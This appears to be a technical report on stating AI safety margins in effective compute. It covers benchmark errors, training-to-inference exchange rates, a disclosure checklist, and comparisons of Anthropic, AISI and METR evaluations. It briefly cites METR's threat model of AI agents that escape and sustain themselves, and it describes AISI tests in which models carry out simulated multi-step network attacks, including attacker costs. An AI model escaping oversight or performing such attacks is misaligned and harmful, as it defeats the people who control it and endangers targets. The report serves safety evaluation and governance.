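An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a small error in the score there causes a large error in the compute estimate. The table shows how much a 2-point error in either direction changes the estimate on a curve as steep as HumanEval's.

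| Measured score | Lowest compute, relative to the estimate | Highest compute, relative to the estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 80% | 0.79x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 95% | 0.49x | 2.9x | 5.8x |
| 98% | 0.24x | No limit | No limit |

At a score of 95 per cent, the uncertainty is almost as large as a 6x margin. An error of 2 points is not unusual, since chance alone gives a score of 95 per cent on a 200-question test a standard error of 1.5 points. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 5 per cent has the same total uncertainty.

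Faulty questions can lower a test's maximum achievable score. Suppose that 3 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, so that even a perfect model scores 97 per cent. A model at 95 per cent is then 2 points below the maximum rather than 5. A tester who fits a curve that rises to 100 per cent will understate the model's effective compute by a factor of 6, so a model already at the threshold would appear to have a 6x margin.

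On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25 per cent on average, so a score of 27 per cent with an error of 2 points is consistent with no ability. Such a score can help to set an upper limit on effective compute but not a lower one. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem with new, very hard benchmarks. Because most models score close to zero on them, the fitted model probably overestimates their difficulty. If a developer used such a benchmark to define a threshold, the threshold would seem farther away than it is.

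An index reduces these errors by including some tests of suitable difficulty for each model, but it can hide differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index values predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken. If a model scores 60 per cent on a coding test where its index value predicts 50, its effective compute on that test is 2.2 times what the index implies (again using the HumanEval steepness). The coding figure is probably more relevant to a threshold about cyberattacks.

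The weights in the index are also partly accidental. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double the influence of its questions, even if the models and questions stayed the same.

### Beyond the largest reference model

Usually, no model built with the reference recipe is as capable as the threshold requires, and sometimes none is as capable as the system under test. The tester must then extend the curve and guess its shape. Davidson and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The agent method LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent method, while GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute. Extending a straight line through the two GPT models, with compute on a log scale, makes the LATS improvement equivalent to increasing training compute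 by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400.

The estimate of 2.6 OOM, or about 400x, is extrapolated from data that cover only one OOM. If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher instead of 15, the estimate would have been 89x. A straight line also ignores the ceiling on scores. LATS reached 71 per cent, where an S-shaped curve would already be flattening, so the plain models might have needed even more compute than the line suggests. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain for lack of data.

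A tester can measure part of this error in advance by fitting the curve only to the smaller reference models and using it to predict the scores of the largest ones, as Ruan and colleagues did. If a curve fitted up to 10²⁴ FLOP places a known 10²⁵ FLOP model at 3 × 10²⁵, it is wrong by a factor of 3 when extrapolated by one order of magnitude. A 6x margin that depends on a similar extrapolation could then be as small as 2x.

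## One margin computed under each convention

A developer can truthfully describe the same model as 6x, 23x, $7 or 7.9 points below a capability threshold. An invented example shows which of these differences matter. Suppose that, at 100,000 tokens per task, a model would need six times its training compute to reach the threshold. An actor with access to the current model plans to use 1 million tokens per task, and the developer wants to know whether that is enough to reach the threshold.

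The example needs three more assumptions:

- The exchange rate is 1.16 OOM of tokens per OOM of training, the corrected figure from the GPQA comparison.
- A model's active parameters grow with the square root of its training compute.
- Tokens cost $10 per million.

The results are arithmetic from these assumptions, not published measurements.

### Tokens per task or FLOP per task

With tokens fixed at 100,000 per task, the gap is 6x, or 0.778 OOM. The actor's tenfold increase in tokens has the same effect as

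10^(1/1.16) = 10^0.862 ≈ 7.3 times the training compute

This leaves a margin of 6/7.3, or 0.82x, so the model is past the threshold for this actor.

The gap looks much wider if the developer fixes the FLOP per task instead. A model with six times the training compute has 2.45 times the parameters, so it would exceed the original FLOP budget if it still wrote 100,000 tokens. It has to write fewer tokens, which lowers its performance, and still more training has to make up for the loss. Each OOM of training takes away half an OOM of tokens, which is equivalent to losing 0.5/1.16 OOM of training. Only the remaining 0.66/1.16 OOM helps to close the gap:

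log₁₀(gap at fixed FLOP) = 0.778 × 1.16 / 0.66 = 1.37, or about 23x

A model with 23 times the training compute has 4.8 times the parameters and can write only about 21,000 tokens for the same FLOP.

The exchange rate in FLOP is 0.66, so the actor's extra inference is worth 10^(1/0.66), or about 33x. Without intermediate rounding, the margin is 0.71x.

At 1 million tokens per task, a model with 18 per cent less training compute than the current one would still reach the threshold. At the actor's FLOP per task, a model with 29 per cent less training compute would reach it, because a smaller model could generate about 1.2 million tokens with the same FLOP.

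### Why a consistent change of unit keeps the verdict

On a plot of training compute against tokens, the threshold is an iso-capability curve and the actor's system is a point on one side of it. The unit determines the direction in which the developer measures the distance from the point to the curve, but doesn't change the position of either.

The algebra gives the same result. If G is the gap and K is the actor's increase in inference, then

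log M = log G − (log K) / r

Going from tokens to FLOP multiplies both terms on the right by 1.16/0.66, so

log M(FLOP) = 1.76 × log M(tokens)

Multiplying log M by a positive constant can't change its sign, so the verdict stays the same, as it does when the reference recipe changes.

The constant is positive only if the exchange rate in tokens is above 0.5. Suppose the rate is 0.3 for some task. A training run ten times larger then saves 0.3 OOM of tokens, but each token takes 0.5 OOM more compute, so the larger model needs more inference compute for the same result. Training a larger model would never close the gap at fixed FLOP. A developer that applied the formula anyway would get a constant of −1.5 and reach the opposite conclusion.

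A fixed safety buffer needs converting too. Before counting the actor's extra tokens, the example model has a margin of 6x in tokens and 23x in FLOP, so it would fail a rule requiring a 10x margin if the developer used tokens and pass if the developer used FLOP. A 10x margin in tokens is equivalent to a 57x margin in FLOP (10 raised to the power 1.76).

### What can change the verdict

The simplest mistake is to mix the two units. Suppose one team calculates the 23x gap at fixed FLOP, while another calculates that ten times the tokens is worth 7.3x at fixed tokens. Dividing 23 by 7.3 gives a margin of 3.2x for a model that is actually past the threshold. The reverse mistake, dividing the 6x gap at fixed tokens by the 33x gain at fixed FLOP, gives 0.18x. This correctly places the model past the threshold but greatly exaggerates how far.

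A developer can catch this mistake by leaving training compute out of the comparison. At a rate of 1.16, closing a 6x gap takes 6^1.16, or 8, times as many tokens. The actor has 10 times as many, so the margin in tokens is 8/10, or 0.80x. A developer that gets 3.2x by another method knows there is an error.

A different exchange rate can also change the verdict, and here the disagreement is about the facts. The verdict turns at

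r = log K / log G = 1 / log₁₀ 6 ≈ 1.29

At 1.16 the actor reaches the threshold. At 1.4, the rate Ruiloba Portilla states for the same data, the extra tokens are worth only 5.2x, which leaves a margin of 1.2x. In this example, an error in dividing two token counts is enough to make a dangerous system look safe.

A developer that changes the exchange rate must also recalculate the gap at fixed FLOP. At an exchange rate of 1.4, the gap is 16x instead of 23x. The extra inference is worth 13x, which leaves a margin of 1.3x. Keeping the old 23x gap would give a margin of 1.8x.

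The exact rate matters less for actors with much smaller or larger budgets. An actor with twice the tokens would reach the threshold only if the rate were below 0.39. An actor with 100 times the tokens would fall short only if the rate were above 2.57, almost the top of the range estimated from Claude's extended thinking. For the actor with ten times the tokens, however, the compute bands in the GPQA comparison are wide enough to allow rates from 0.8 to 2.3, and therefore margins from 0.34x to 2.2x. A second benchmark in Ruiloba Portilla's project, on reasoning over long texts, suggests a rate of about 1, which would give a margin of 0.6x, though his data are sparse there too.

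All these figures assume that the model keeps improving up to 1 million tokens. If it stopped improving at 500,000, the actor would have only five times the useful tokens, worth 4.0x, and the margin would be 1.5x. The actor can reach the threshold only if the model keeps improving until at least 800,000 tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a plateau measured on an older model could give false reassurance about a newer one.

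### The same margin in dollars and points

The actor ordinarily spends $1 per task. Closing the gap takes about 700,000 extra tokens, or $7, and the actor is willing to buy 900,000 extra, or $9. The actor reaches the threshold with $2 to spare on each task. At an exchange rate of 1.4, closing the gap would take about $11.30, and the actor would be $2.30 short.

If the actor's limit is $10 per task rather than 1 million tokens, the token price can change the verdict. Above $12.50 per million tokens, the actor can't buy the 800,000 tokens the task requires. The verdict then changes because the actor can afford fewer tokens, not because the developer has chosen another unit.

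The score version uses the assumptions of the five-point example, in which the frontier of a capability index rises 15 points a year while effective compute grows 30x. The 6x gap is then 7.9 points and the extra tokens are worth 8.8 points, so the actor's system is 0.9 points past the threshold. If effective compute grew only 15x a year, the system would be 1.1 points past it. The system is past the threshold in both cases because changing the growth rate scales the gap and the value of the tokens by the same factor.

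The conversion matters more when the developer has measured one quantity in points and the other in compute. The 5-point gap was equivalent to 3.1x or 6.7x compute, depending on how fast effective compute grows. Extra tokens equivalent to 5.2x the training compute would take the actor past the threshold in the first case but not in the second. The developer therefore needs evidence for the growth rate it uses in the conversion.

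| Convention | Gap at 100,000 tokens | Value of the actor's extra tokens | Result | At or past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, fixed tokens, r = 1.16 | 6x | 7.3x | 0.82x | Yes |
| Training compute, fixed FLOP, r = 0.66 | 23x | 33x | 0.71x | Yes |
| Tokens, fixed training | 8x | 10x | 0.80x | Yes |
| Dollars per task | $7 | $9 | $2 to spare | Yes |
| Index points | 7.9 | 8.8 | 0.9 points past | Yes |
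| Training compute, fixed tokens, r = 1.4 | 6x | 5.2x | 1.2x | No |
| Training compute, fixed tokens, r = 2 | 6x | 3.2x | 1.9x | No |
| Error: gap at fixed FLOP, tokens valued at fixed tokens | 23x | 7.3x | 3.2x | No, wrongly |
| Error: gap at fixed tokens, tokens valued at fixed FLOP | 6x | 33x | 0.18x | Yes, but the size is wrong |

### When a single scale exists

The calculations above treat training and inference as if they combined into one quantity. This is correct if performance depends on the two inputs only through a single aggregate. For every task j that matters, there must be a function H_j such that

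performance on task j = H_j(G(T, I))

where T is training compute, I is inference per task and G is the aggregate. H_j can differ between tasks, since some tasks are harder than others, but G must be the same for all of them. Otherwise a system could have more effective compute for one task and less for another.

Epoch AI shows how such an aggregate follows from a constant exchange rate. If a developer can divide training by any factor x, multiply inference by x^c and get the same output, then choosing x = T reduces training from T to one unit and raises inference from I to I × T^c. Output therefore depends only on I × T^c. Here c is the exchange rate r, and raising the product to the power 1/r gives T × I^(1/r), the form used in the example.

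The assumption can't hold indefinitely because, as Epoch AI points out, it would eventually imply producing a token with less than 1 FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson mention an earlier attempt to describe the trade-off with a constant-elasticity function, a standard economics formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. That work concluded that the formula might not fit well enough, so Villalobos and Atkinson fitted different functions to different techniques.

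Economists had a similar problem when they tried to represent machines, buildings and vehicles by one quantity called capital. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, describes a method that dates to Wassily Leontief's work in 1947. It requires separability, which means the capital inputs affect production only through their aggregate. The rate at which one machine replaces another then doesn't depend on how much labour the firm employs.

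For AI systems, the user's ability to check answers can play the part of labour. Suppose that

score = log T + q × log I

where q is the quality of the user's checker. The exchange rate is then 1/q. A user with q = 0.9 has a rate of 1.1, and one with q = 0.5 has a rate of 2. At q = 0, extra inference adds nothing. No combination of T and I alone can represent the system's ability for all these users, so a developer has to fix the checker before it can state one multiple.

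Diewert names two difficulties with the method, and both apply to effective compute. Separability may not hold in practice, and even when it holds, the form of the aggregate is usually unknown. A developer therefore needs evidence that the exchange rate is the same across the relevant tasks, and an estimate of that rate.

Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, found that even an approximate aggregate requires the conditions to hold approximately, unless the functions behave more and more irregularly as the approximation improves. In a later survey, *Aggregation in Production Functions*, Felipe and Fisher (2003) warned economists of "insurmountable aggregation problems" in the production functions of whole economies, which involve many firms and kinds of goods. Combining two inputs for one AI system is an easier problem, so their pessimism applies only in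 part.

The size of the error depends on how far the actor's budget is from the reference budget. If two tasks have exchange rates of 1.16 and 1.4, using one rate for both misstates effective compute by 1.1x at twice the reference tokens, 1.4x at ten times, and 2.0x at 100 times. A common scale may therefore be good enough only for small changes in inference.

The justification for using dollars is separate and comes from John Hicks's theorem that a group of goods behaves like a single good if their prices always change in the same proportion. Diewert notes that this theorem restricts prices rather than technology, and that approximate proportionality may be enough for empirical work. A fall in chip prices that lowered the costs of training and inference by the same proportion would meet the condition, but a provider's discount on tokens would not, because the cost of a training run would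 stay the same. The theorem also assumes that the buyer can choose the best mix of goods at the given prices, and an attacker who can buy tokens but has no means of training a model can't do this.

Price indexes have a further problem that affects safety margins. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) explains the cost-of-living index that A. A. Konüs proposed in 1924. The index is the minimum a household must spend to reach a given standard of living at new prices, divided by the minimum at old prices. It can vary with the standard of living chosen, so a rise in food prices can produce different inflation rates for poor and rich households. The index is the same at every standard only in special cases, such as when households divide their spending in the same proportions as they grow richer.

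The exchange rate in the board game Hex depended on the level of play in the same way. If a dangerous task behaved like Hex, an actor with ten times the tokens and a 6x gap would appear to fall short of the threshold at the weak players' rate and to go far past it at the strong players' rate. Unlike a consumer price index, which has no single correct standard of living, a safety margin has a natural reference level, the performance at the threshold, so the developer should measure the exchange rate as close to that level as it can.

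### Two tasks that no single multiple can describe

Different tasks can have similar exchange rates between inference and training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that taking ten times as many samples improved results on a mathematics test as much as about 5x the training compute. On a coding test, 1,000x the inference matched slightly more than 100x the training compute. Each order of magnitude of training compute was therefore equivalent to about 1.43 orders of magnitude of inference on the mathematics test and just under 1.5 on the coding test. These rates are close enough to use one scale for both tasks for most purposes, at least within the ranges measured.

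Suppose task A has a rate of 1 and task B has a rate of 2, both within the range of published estimates. Task A might be finding a software flaw that an automatic test can confirm, and task B might be planning laboratory work that the user can't easily check. System P is the current model with ten times the usual number of tokens. System Q has five times the training compute and the usual number of tokens. The threshold for each task is 6x.

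| System | Training compute | Tokens | Effective compute on task A | Effective compute on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1x | 10x | 10x | 3.2x |
| Q | 5x | 1x | 5x | 5x |

System P is better than system Q at task A and worse at task B. A single number that puts either system above the other gives the wrong order for one task, and giving them the same number is wrong for both. Better measurement can't solve this, because the systems really do rank differently on the two tasks.

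Averaging would also hide the fact that system P is well past the threshold for task A, because P's geometric mean of 5.6x is below both thresholds. The developer needs to report two margins for P, 0.6x on task A and 1.9x on task B. If passing either threshold triggers the same safeguards, the smaller margin determines whether the developer has to apply them.

### A planning unit, a range or a direct test

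Some analysts keep a single scale because their question requires one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an "inference multiplier" to combine training and additional inference into one total for capability, then accounts for the high cost of running the extra tasks at scale. A single scale seems reasonable for forecasting a whole economy, where errors on individual tasks may partly cancel out, but it is less suitable for a safety threshold, which may depend on one unusual task.

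A developer planning a training run has a better case for using a single unit, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet but can choose how much compute to use. Ruiloba Portilla's case for keeping training-compute thresholds is likewise stronger for limiting future training runs than for declaring an existing model safe, since a tester can run that model with more tokens.

Reporting a range over several conventions is more cautious, but it can mislead if the range mixes changes of unit with real uncertainty. In the example, 0.71x and 0.82x are the same result in two units, so the narrow range between them does not show that the result is precise. Including the false 3.2x would only add a mistake. A more useful range keeps the unit fixed and varies the exchange rate. That range is 0.34x to 2.2x, which shows that the evidence does not settle the verdict.

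The most direct alternative is to drop the ratio and test the model at a stated budget. *The Inference Gap* recommends that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call and run dangerous-capability evaluations at the largest budget available to users. Such a test needs no exchange rate and reveals any plateau that a formula would miss.

A per-call limit can still understate how much an actor will use. The same paper notes that an AI agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. At 100,000 tokens per call, 200 calls would use 20 million tokens, twenty times the budget in the example. Users of a model with public weights can choose their own budget. For these models, the paper proposes disclosure in the model's documentation, which informs evaluators but doesn't limit the budget.

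Direct tests also have sampling error, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose the current model scores 50 per cent at 100,000 tokens on a test whose curve is as steep as HumanEval's. A threshold 6x away in effective compute corresponds to a score of 71.1 per cent. At 1 million tokens, the model should score 73.1 per cent if the exchange rate is 1.16 and 69.6 per cent if it is 1.4. On a 200-question test, the standard error is about 3.3 points, too large to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The test would need about 3,500 questions for a true score of 69.6 per cent to be two standard errors below the threshold. At $10 per question, the tokens would cost about $35,000, which a large developer can easily afford, but writing thousands of independent questions about a rare dangerous ability may be impossible.

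If a model already exists, a direct test should therefore take priority over a calculated margin, and a result close to the threshold should count as undecided. The calculated margin is still useful for deciding how much larger the next model can be. If the exchange rate is 2, the developer in the example could increase training compute 1.9-fold before the actor with ten times the tokens reached the threshold. If the rate is 1.4, the limit is 1.2-fold, and if it is 1.16, the current model is already too capable.

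## Writing and checking a margin statement

The invented model in the worked example was 6x below its threshold at 100,000 tokens per task and past it at 1 million. A reader who sees only "6x" can't tell that the model passes the threshold with a larger token budget, so a developer has to publish its assumptions with the number.

A reporting standard already exists for some of the tests behind such margins. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist, written in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It covers which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how many times the evaluators ran the test, and whether the report includes a prediction of near-term performance. The summary checklist has no entry for a compute multiple or an exchange rate, so a margin statement needs its own checklist.

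### What to state

A usable margin statement contains nine items:

1. The threshold and the tasks that represent it. One model can be close to a cyber threshold and far from a biological one.
2. The reference recipe, including its dataset and date. A 6x margin in an old recipe's units can be 4.45x in the current one's.
3. The training total and what it includes. Totals for one model can differ tenfold, and a compute multiplier is valid only for the total that produced it.
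4. The inference budget per task and the number of attempts. A user with a larger budget has a smaller margin.
5. The checker. Many attempts help only a user who can recognise a correct answer.
6. The exchange rate, the tasks and budgets behind it, and whether it counts tokens or FLOP. Without it, nobody can adjust the margin to another budget.
7. Elicitation. The reader needs to know which tools, prompts and fine-tuning the test included, because the margin still has to cover the rest.
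8. The actor, with a budget and a means of access.
9. The range. The developer should vary the uncertain inputs within one unit and list translations into other units separately, since a spread that comes only from units isn't uncertainty.

A model's measured capability depends on its inference budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the longest cyber task it completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Limits on turns, money or running time can also end an attempt early, so AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* asks evaluators to publish those limits too.

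The checker affects results even when the tasks stay the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks under two conditions. The model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct in one condition, and received only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other. The correctness feedback made the most difference on a test of expert knowledge and one of software engineering, where the model could use it to keep searching.

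### A complete statement

Here is a full statement for Heron, an invented model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Solving half of 100 private network-attack tasks |
| Reference recipe | The developer's recipe and dataset of January 2026 |
| Training total | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including all reinforcement learning attempts and private synthetic data, but not teacher models or abandoned runs |
| Compute multiplier | 1.5 on the same count, measured at 10²⁴ FLOP |
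| Effective compute | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Heron and 2.4 × 10²⁶ for the threshold, a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way |
| Reference inference budget | 1 million tokens per task (input, output and reasoning) in one attempt |
| Checker | The test environment tells the model whether the attack worked |
| Exchange rate | 1.5 OOM of tokens per OOM of training (range 1.2 to 2.0), measured on these tasks up to 10 million tokens |
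| Elicitation | The developer's best scaffold, on a version without safety training. Later enhancements are not included |
| Actor | A criminal group with a paid account and 10 million tokens per task, or $100 at an assumed list price of $10 per million in October 2026 |
| Margin | 8x at the reference budget and 1.7x for the actor |
| Range for the actor | 1.2x to 2.5x over the exchange rates, or 0.6x to 5.1x if the threshold forecast also varies |
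| Direct test | 26 per cent of tasks at 1 million tokens and 43 per cent at 10 million, with a standard error of about 5 points |
| Decision | The developer treats the threshold as reached |

The actor's tenfold increase in tokens is worth 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6 times the training compute, which leaves a margin of 8/4.6, or 1.7x. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, the same margin at fixed FLOP is 2.3x. Closing the gap would take about 23 million tokens per task, which would cost $226, and the group has $100. All three versions put Heron below the threshold, as they should, because a consistent change of unit doesn't change the result.

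The developer still treats the threshold as reached, because the direct score of 43 per cent is less than two standard errors below 50. The low end of the compute range also leaves no room for a larger model. If the developer had published only the 8x figure, readers would not have seen the score, its standard error or the compute range that led to this decision.

### Faults and the questions that expose them

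A reviewer usually sees only the finished report, so it helps to know how common mistakes look on the page.

| Fault | What it looks like | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a buffer in one unit and spending it in another | Two multiples in different sections, neither with a unit | Did each calculation hold tokens or FLOP fixed? |
| Counting a gain twice | Separate credits for reasoning training and for long answers | How many tokens did the model use when you measured each gain? |
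| Changing the reference recipe | A new baseline model or dataset since the last report | What was the last report's margin in the new unit? |
| Calling tokens compute | A chart labelled "compute" that plots tokens | Which tokens does it count, and how many active parameters does the model have? |
| Calling a list price a cost | Tokens multiplied by a posted price, with no date or buyer | Who would pay this, and what did the test runs cost? |
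| Taking a multiple from an easy benchmark | A score near the maximum, or a test unrelated to the threat | What is the multiple on the dangerous task? |
| Mistaking a limit for a plateau | A curve that goes flat near the longest run | Why did the runs end? |

Mixing units would nearly triple Heron's calculated margin. Heron's gap is 8x at fixed tokens, which is about 23x at fixed FLOP. The extra tokens are worth 4.6x at fixed tokens, so dividing 8x by 4.6x gives the correct margin of 1.7x. Dividing the fixed-FLOP gap by 4.6x gives 4.9x instead. Both inputs are correct, so a reviewer who checks each one separately won't find the error.

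The sign of double counting is that the developer measured both gains at the same long token budget.

If the baseline changes between reports, a large jump in effective compute can go unnoticed even when every reported step is small. Suppose a developer's first model uses 1 unit of compute, divided efficiently between parameters and data. The second model is smaller and trained on far more data to make it cheap to run. It uses 3 units and performs about as well as the first. The third uses 11 units, again divided efficiently. Neither step reaches 4x in raw compute (3/1 is 3 and 11/3 is 3.7), but the third model has about 11 times the effective compute of the second. The reviewer should ask for the distance in effective compute from the last fully tested model, measured with one recipe.

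Token counts depend on the software around the model, called the scaffold, and on which tokens are counted. In its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens on each action. METR warns that such differences can make direct comparisons of token use misleading. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those used by the separate model that grades answers. A team that counted only output tokens would report a much smaller total for the same run.

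List price and actual cost can differ greatly. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while multiplying the limit by $10 per million tokens would give $500.

A multiple taken from the wrong benchmark can mislead a developer. Every model that AISI tested on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, stopped improving within the usual token budget, while about 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks needed 10 million tokens or more. A developer that took its exchange rate from HealthBench would wrongly conclude that extra tokens don't help a hacker.

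McFadyen and colleagues point out that turn limits and timeouts can flatten a curve even when the model hasn't reached the limit of its ability. The developer can establish the cause by listing how many runs succeeded, how many the model abandoned and how many hit each turn or time limit.

### Three published statements

Few published documents give a safety margin in effective compute, but several give parts of one. The table compares a developer's compliance statement with two evaluators' reports.

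| Item | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.1 | AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and tasks | A 4x trigger on unnamed tests | Named tasks, no threshold | 170 tasks, and a 20-hour level that METR still considers safe |
| Reference recipe | Baseline model only | None | None |
| Training total | None | None | None |
| Tokens and attempts | None | 100 million tokens, 10 attempts | 32 million tokens per attempt |
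| Exchange rate | None | Score against tokens only | Score against tokens only |
| Elicitation | A separate six-month trigger | Explicit instructions to attack, with network access | METR's scaffold, compared with two others |
| Actor | None | Someone already inside a weakly defended network, with no stated budget | OpenAI's own agents over the next six months |
| Range | None | Lowest and highest runs | A 95 per cent interval and a worst-case forecast |

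Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 explains that the company did not have to repeat its full assessment because the new model had neither a 4x increase in effective compute over Claude Opus 4 nor six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation. Outsiders can roughly check the six-month condition, because Anthropic had published the Opus 4 system card only three months earlier. They cannot check the 4x condition from the compliance statement, which gives no multiple, so the increase could have been 1.2x or 3.9x.

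The statement also gives only the distance between two models, which doesn't show how close either one is to a threshold. Anthropic did run voluntary automated tests, and scores on the dangerous tasks are better evidence of safety than a small increase in effective compute over the last model. But Anthropic could have published the measured multiple and the weights used to calculate it without revealing the size of either model.

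Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The report also states that performance was still rising at the budget limit of 100 million tokens, so readers can tell that the result is a lower bound. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also found no plateau in seven older models.

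The report on Mythos doesn't mention whether the model learned that an attempt had worked. McFadyen and colleagues, who use AISI's data on a newer version of the model, say that it did but got no signal of partial progress.

The most useful missing item for judging an attacker is the cost. In the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley takes a figure of about $80 for the best 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6 from AISI's paper, and adds that Mythos costs five times as much per token. If Mythos used the same mix of tokens, an attempt would cost $400, ten attempts $4,000 and each success about $1,300. A human expert would cost $2,000 at the wage assumed earlier. This is a rough estimate for an easy target, since the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

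METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to a margin, though its unit is the time horizon. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR considers even a 20-hour horizon too low for a catastrophe through automated AI research or through agents that escape and sustain themselves. The model's time horizon was therefore at least 7.4x below the level of concern. METR's worst-case forecast for April 2026, six months ahead, was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes, which would still leave a margin of 1.5x.

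These are not multiples of compute, but they convert easily into time. METR mentions two trends, with doublings every seven months and every four months. The 7.4x margin would last about 20 months on the first trend and 12 on the second. Starting from the top of the 95 per cent interval, 5 hours and 50 minutes, it would last about 12 months or 7.

The only information about compute in METR's post is OpenAI's assurance that the measured abilities fit trends in "the scaleup of effective training compute". METR discloses that it did not verify this assurance and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It also warns that an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend, which an outsider can't anticipate without a figure for effective compute.

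Some statements of distance have no unit. In the system card for the same model, OpenAI expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a comparison that is mainly useful to readers who have a margin for Mythos.

### Choosing a convention for the decision

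Staff who schedule tests during a training run should use training-equivalent FLOP under the current recipe, because they can read the FLOP count every day. They should plan from the low end of the range. If that is 2x and effective compute grows 1.3x during testing, the test has to start before effective compute has grown by 2/1.3, or about 1.5x. Staff also need a calendar limit, because the FLOP count doesn't reflect improvements in scaffolds and prompts.

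For misuse by an outside actor, the evaluator should test the model directly at that actor's budget and report the result in dollars per success. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success on difficult tasks falls as the token limit rises and then increases again, because long runs continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. An attacker can choose the token limit that minimizes the cost per success, so that minimum is the relevant figure. The evaluator should also publish the rest of the cost curve, which covers attackers with smaller and larger budgets.

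Capability scores on the same tasks with the same token budgets are the best way to compare developers. Distances to each company's own threshold don't compare well because companies define their thresholds differently. According to METR's survey of safety policies, Meta considers how far a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, while OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks. A model with a 6x margin under one company's threshold could therefore have a 3x margin under the other's.

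The shared budget also has to be large enough. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that time horizons stay measurable and comparable, but acknowledges that this limit is relatively low and that recent models benefit disproportionately from a larger one. The trend in cyber horizons over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper when measured at 50 million tokens. Evaluators could report results at both budgets, using the low one for continuity and the high one to compare the newest models.

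A legal threshold works best in raw training FLOP, counted by published rules. Effective compute depends on a multiplier that changes with the reference recipe and that a company and a regulator could dispute for years. The raw count doesn't account for better algorithms or extra inference, so the law should use it only to select models for closer scrutiny.

Ord describes an extended compute threshold that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models above a lower limit, such as 10²⁴, that developers had trained to use large amounts of inference. He warns that this would blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds practical. Regulators could instead rely on capability tests with large inference budgets, which he thinks the EU's AI Act would allow but California's Senate Bill 53 would not.

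The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies could usefully include a margin statement there to report how far the model is from the next tier.

### Trade secrets and ratios

Developers can object that a full statement would help their competitors. A training total suggests how much a company spent, and a compute multiplier shows how good its new methods are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to redact its risk reports to protect technical details of its models and training methods.

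The objection is reasonable for the training total, the recipe and the multiplier. It is much weaker for the token budget, the number of attempts, the checker and the assumed actor, because these describe the test and reveal little about how the developer built the model. AISI already publishes several of these test details for other companies' models.

Ratios can replace most of the sensitive numbers. Heron's developer could publish the 8x and 1.7x margins and say that it measured the multiplier in a run one-twentieth the size of the full run. It could also report that Heron has 2.5 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. None of this requires disclosing a FLOP total, and a reader could still use the exchange rate to work out the margin for a different actor.

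Ratios can leak information when outsiders have their own estimates. If analysts believe that Heron used twice the raw compute of the earlier model, they can infer from the 2.5x increase that the new recipe is 1.25 times as efficient. The developer can prevent this by publishing a band, such as "2x to 4x", but a band that wide is useful only when the margin is much larger.

Outsiders cannot verify a ratio without the numbers behind it. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share them with an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction and lets external reviewers see the reports with few or no redactions. The reviewers are not allowed to publish a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can say whether they disagree with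 the company's conclusions.

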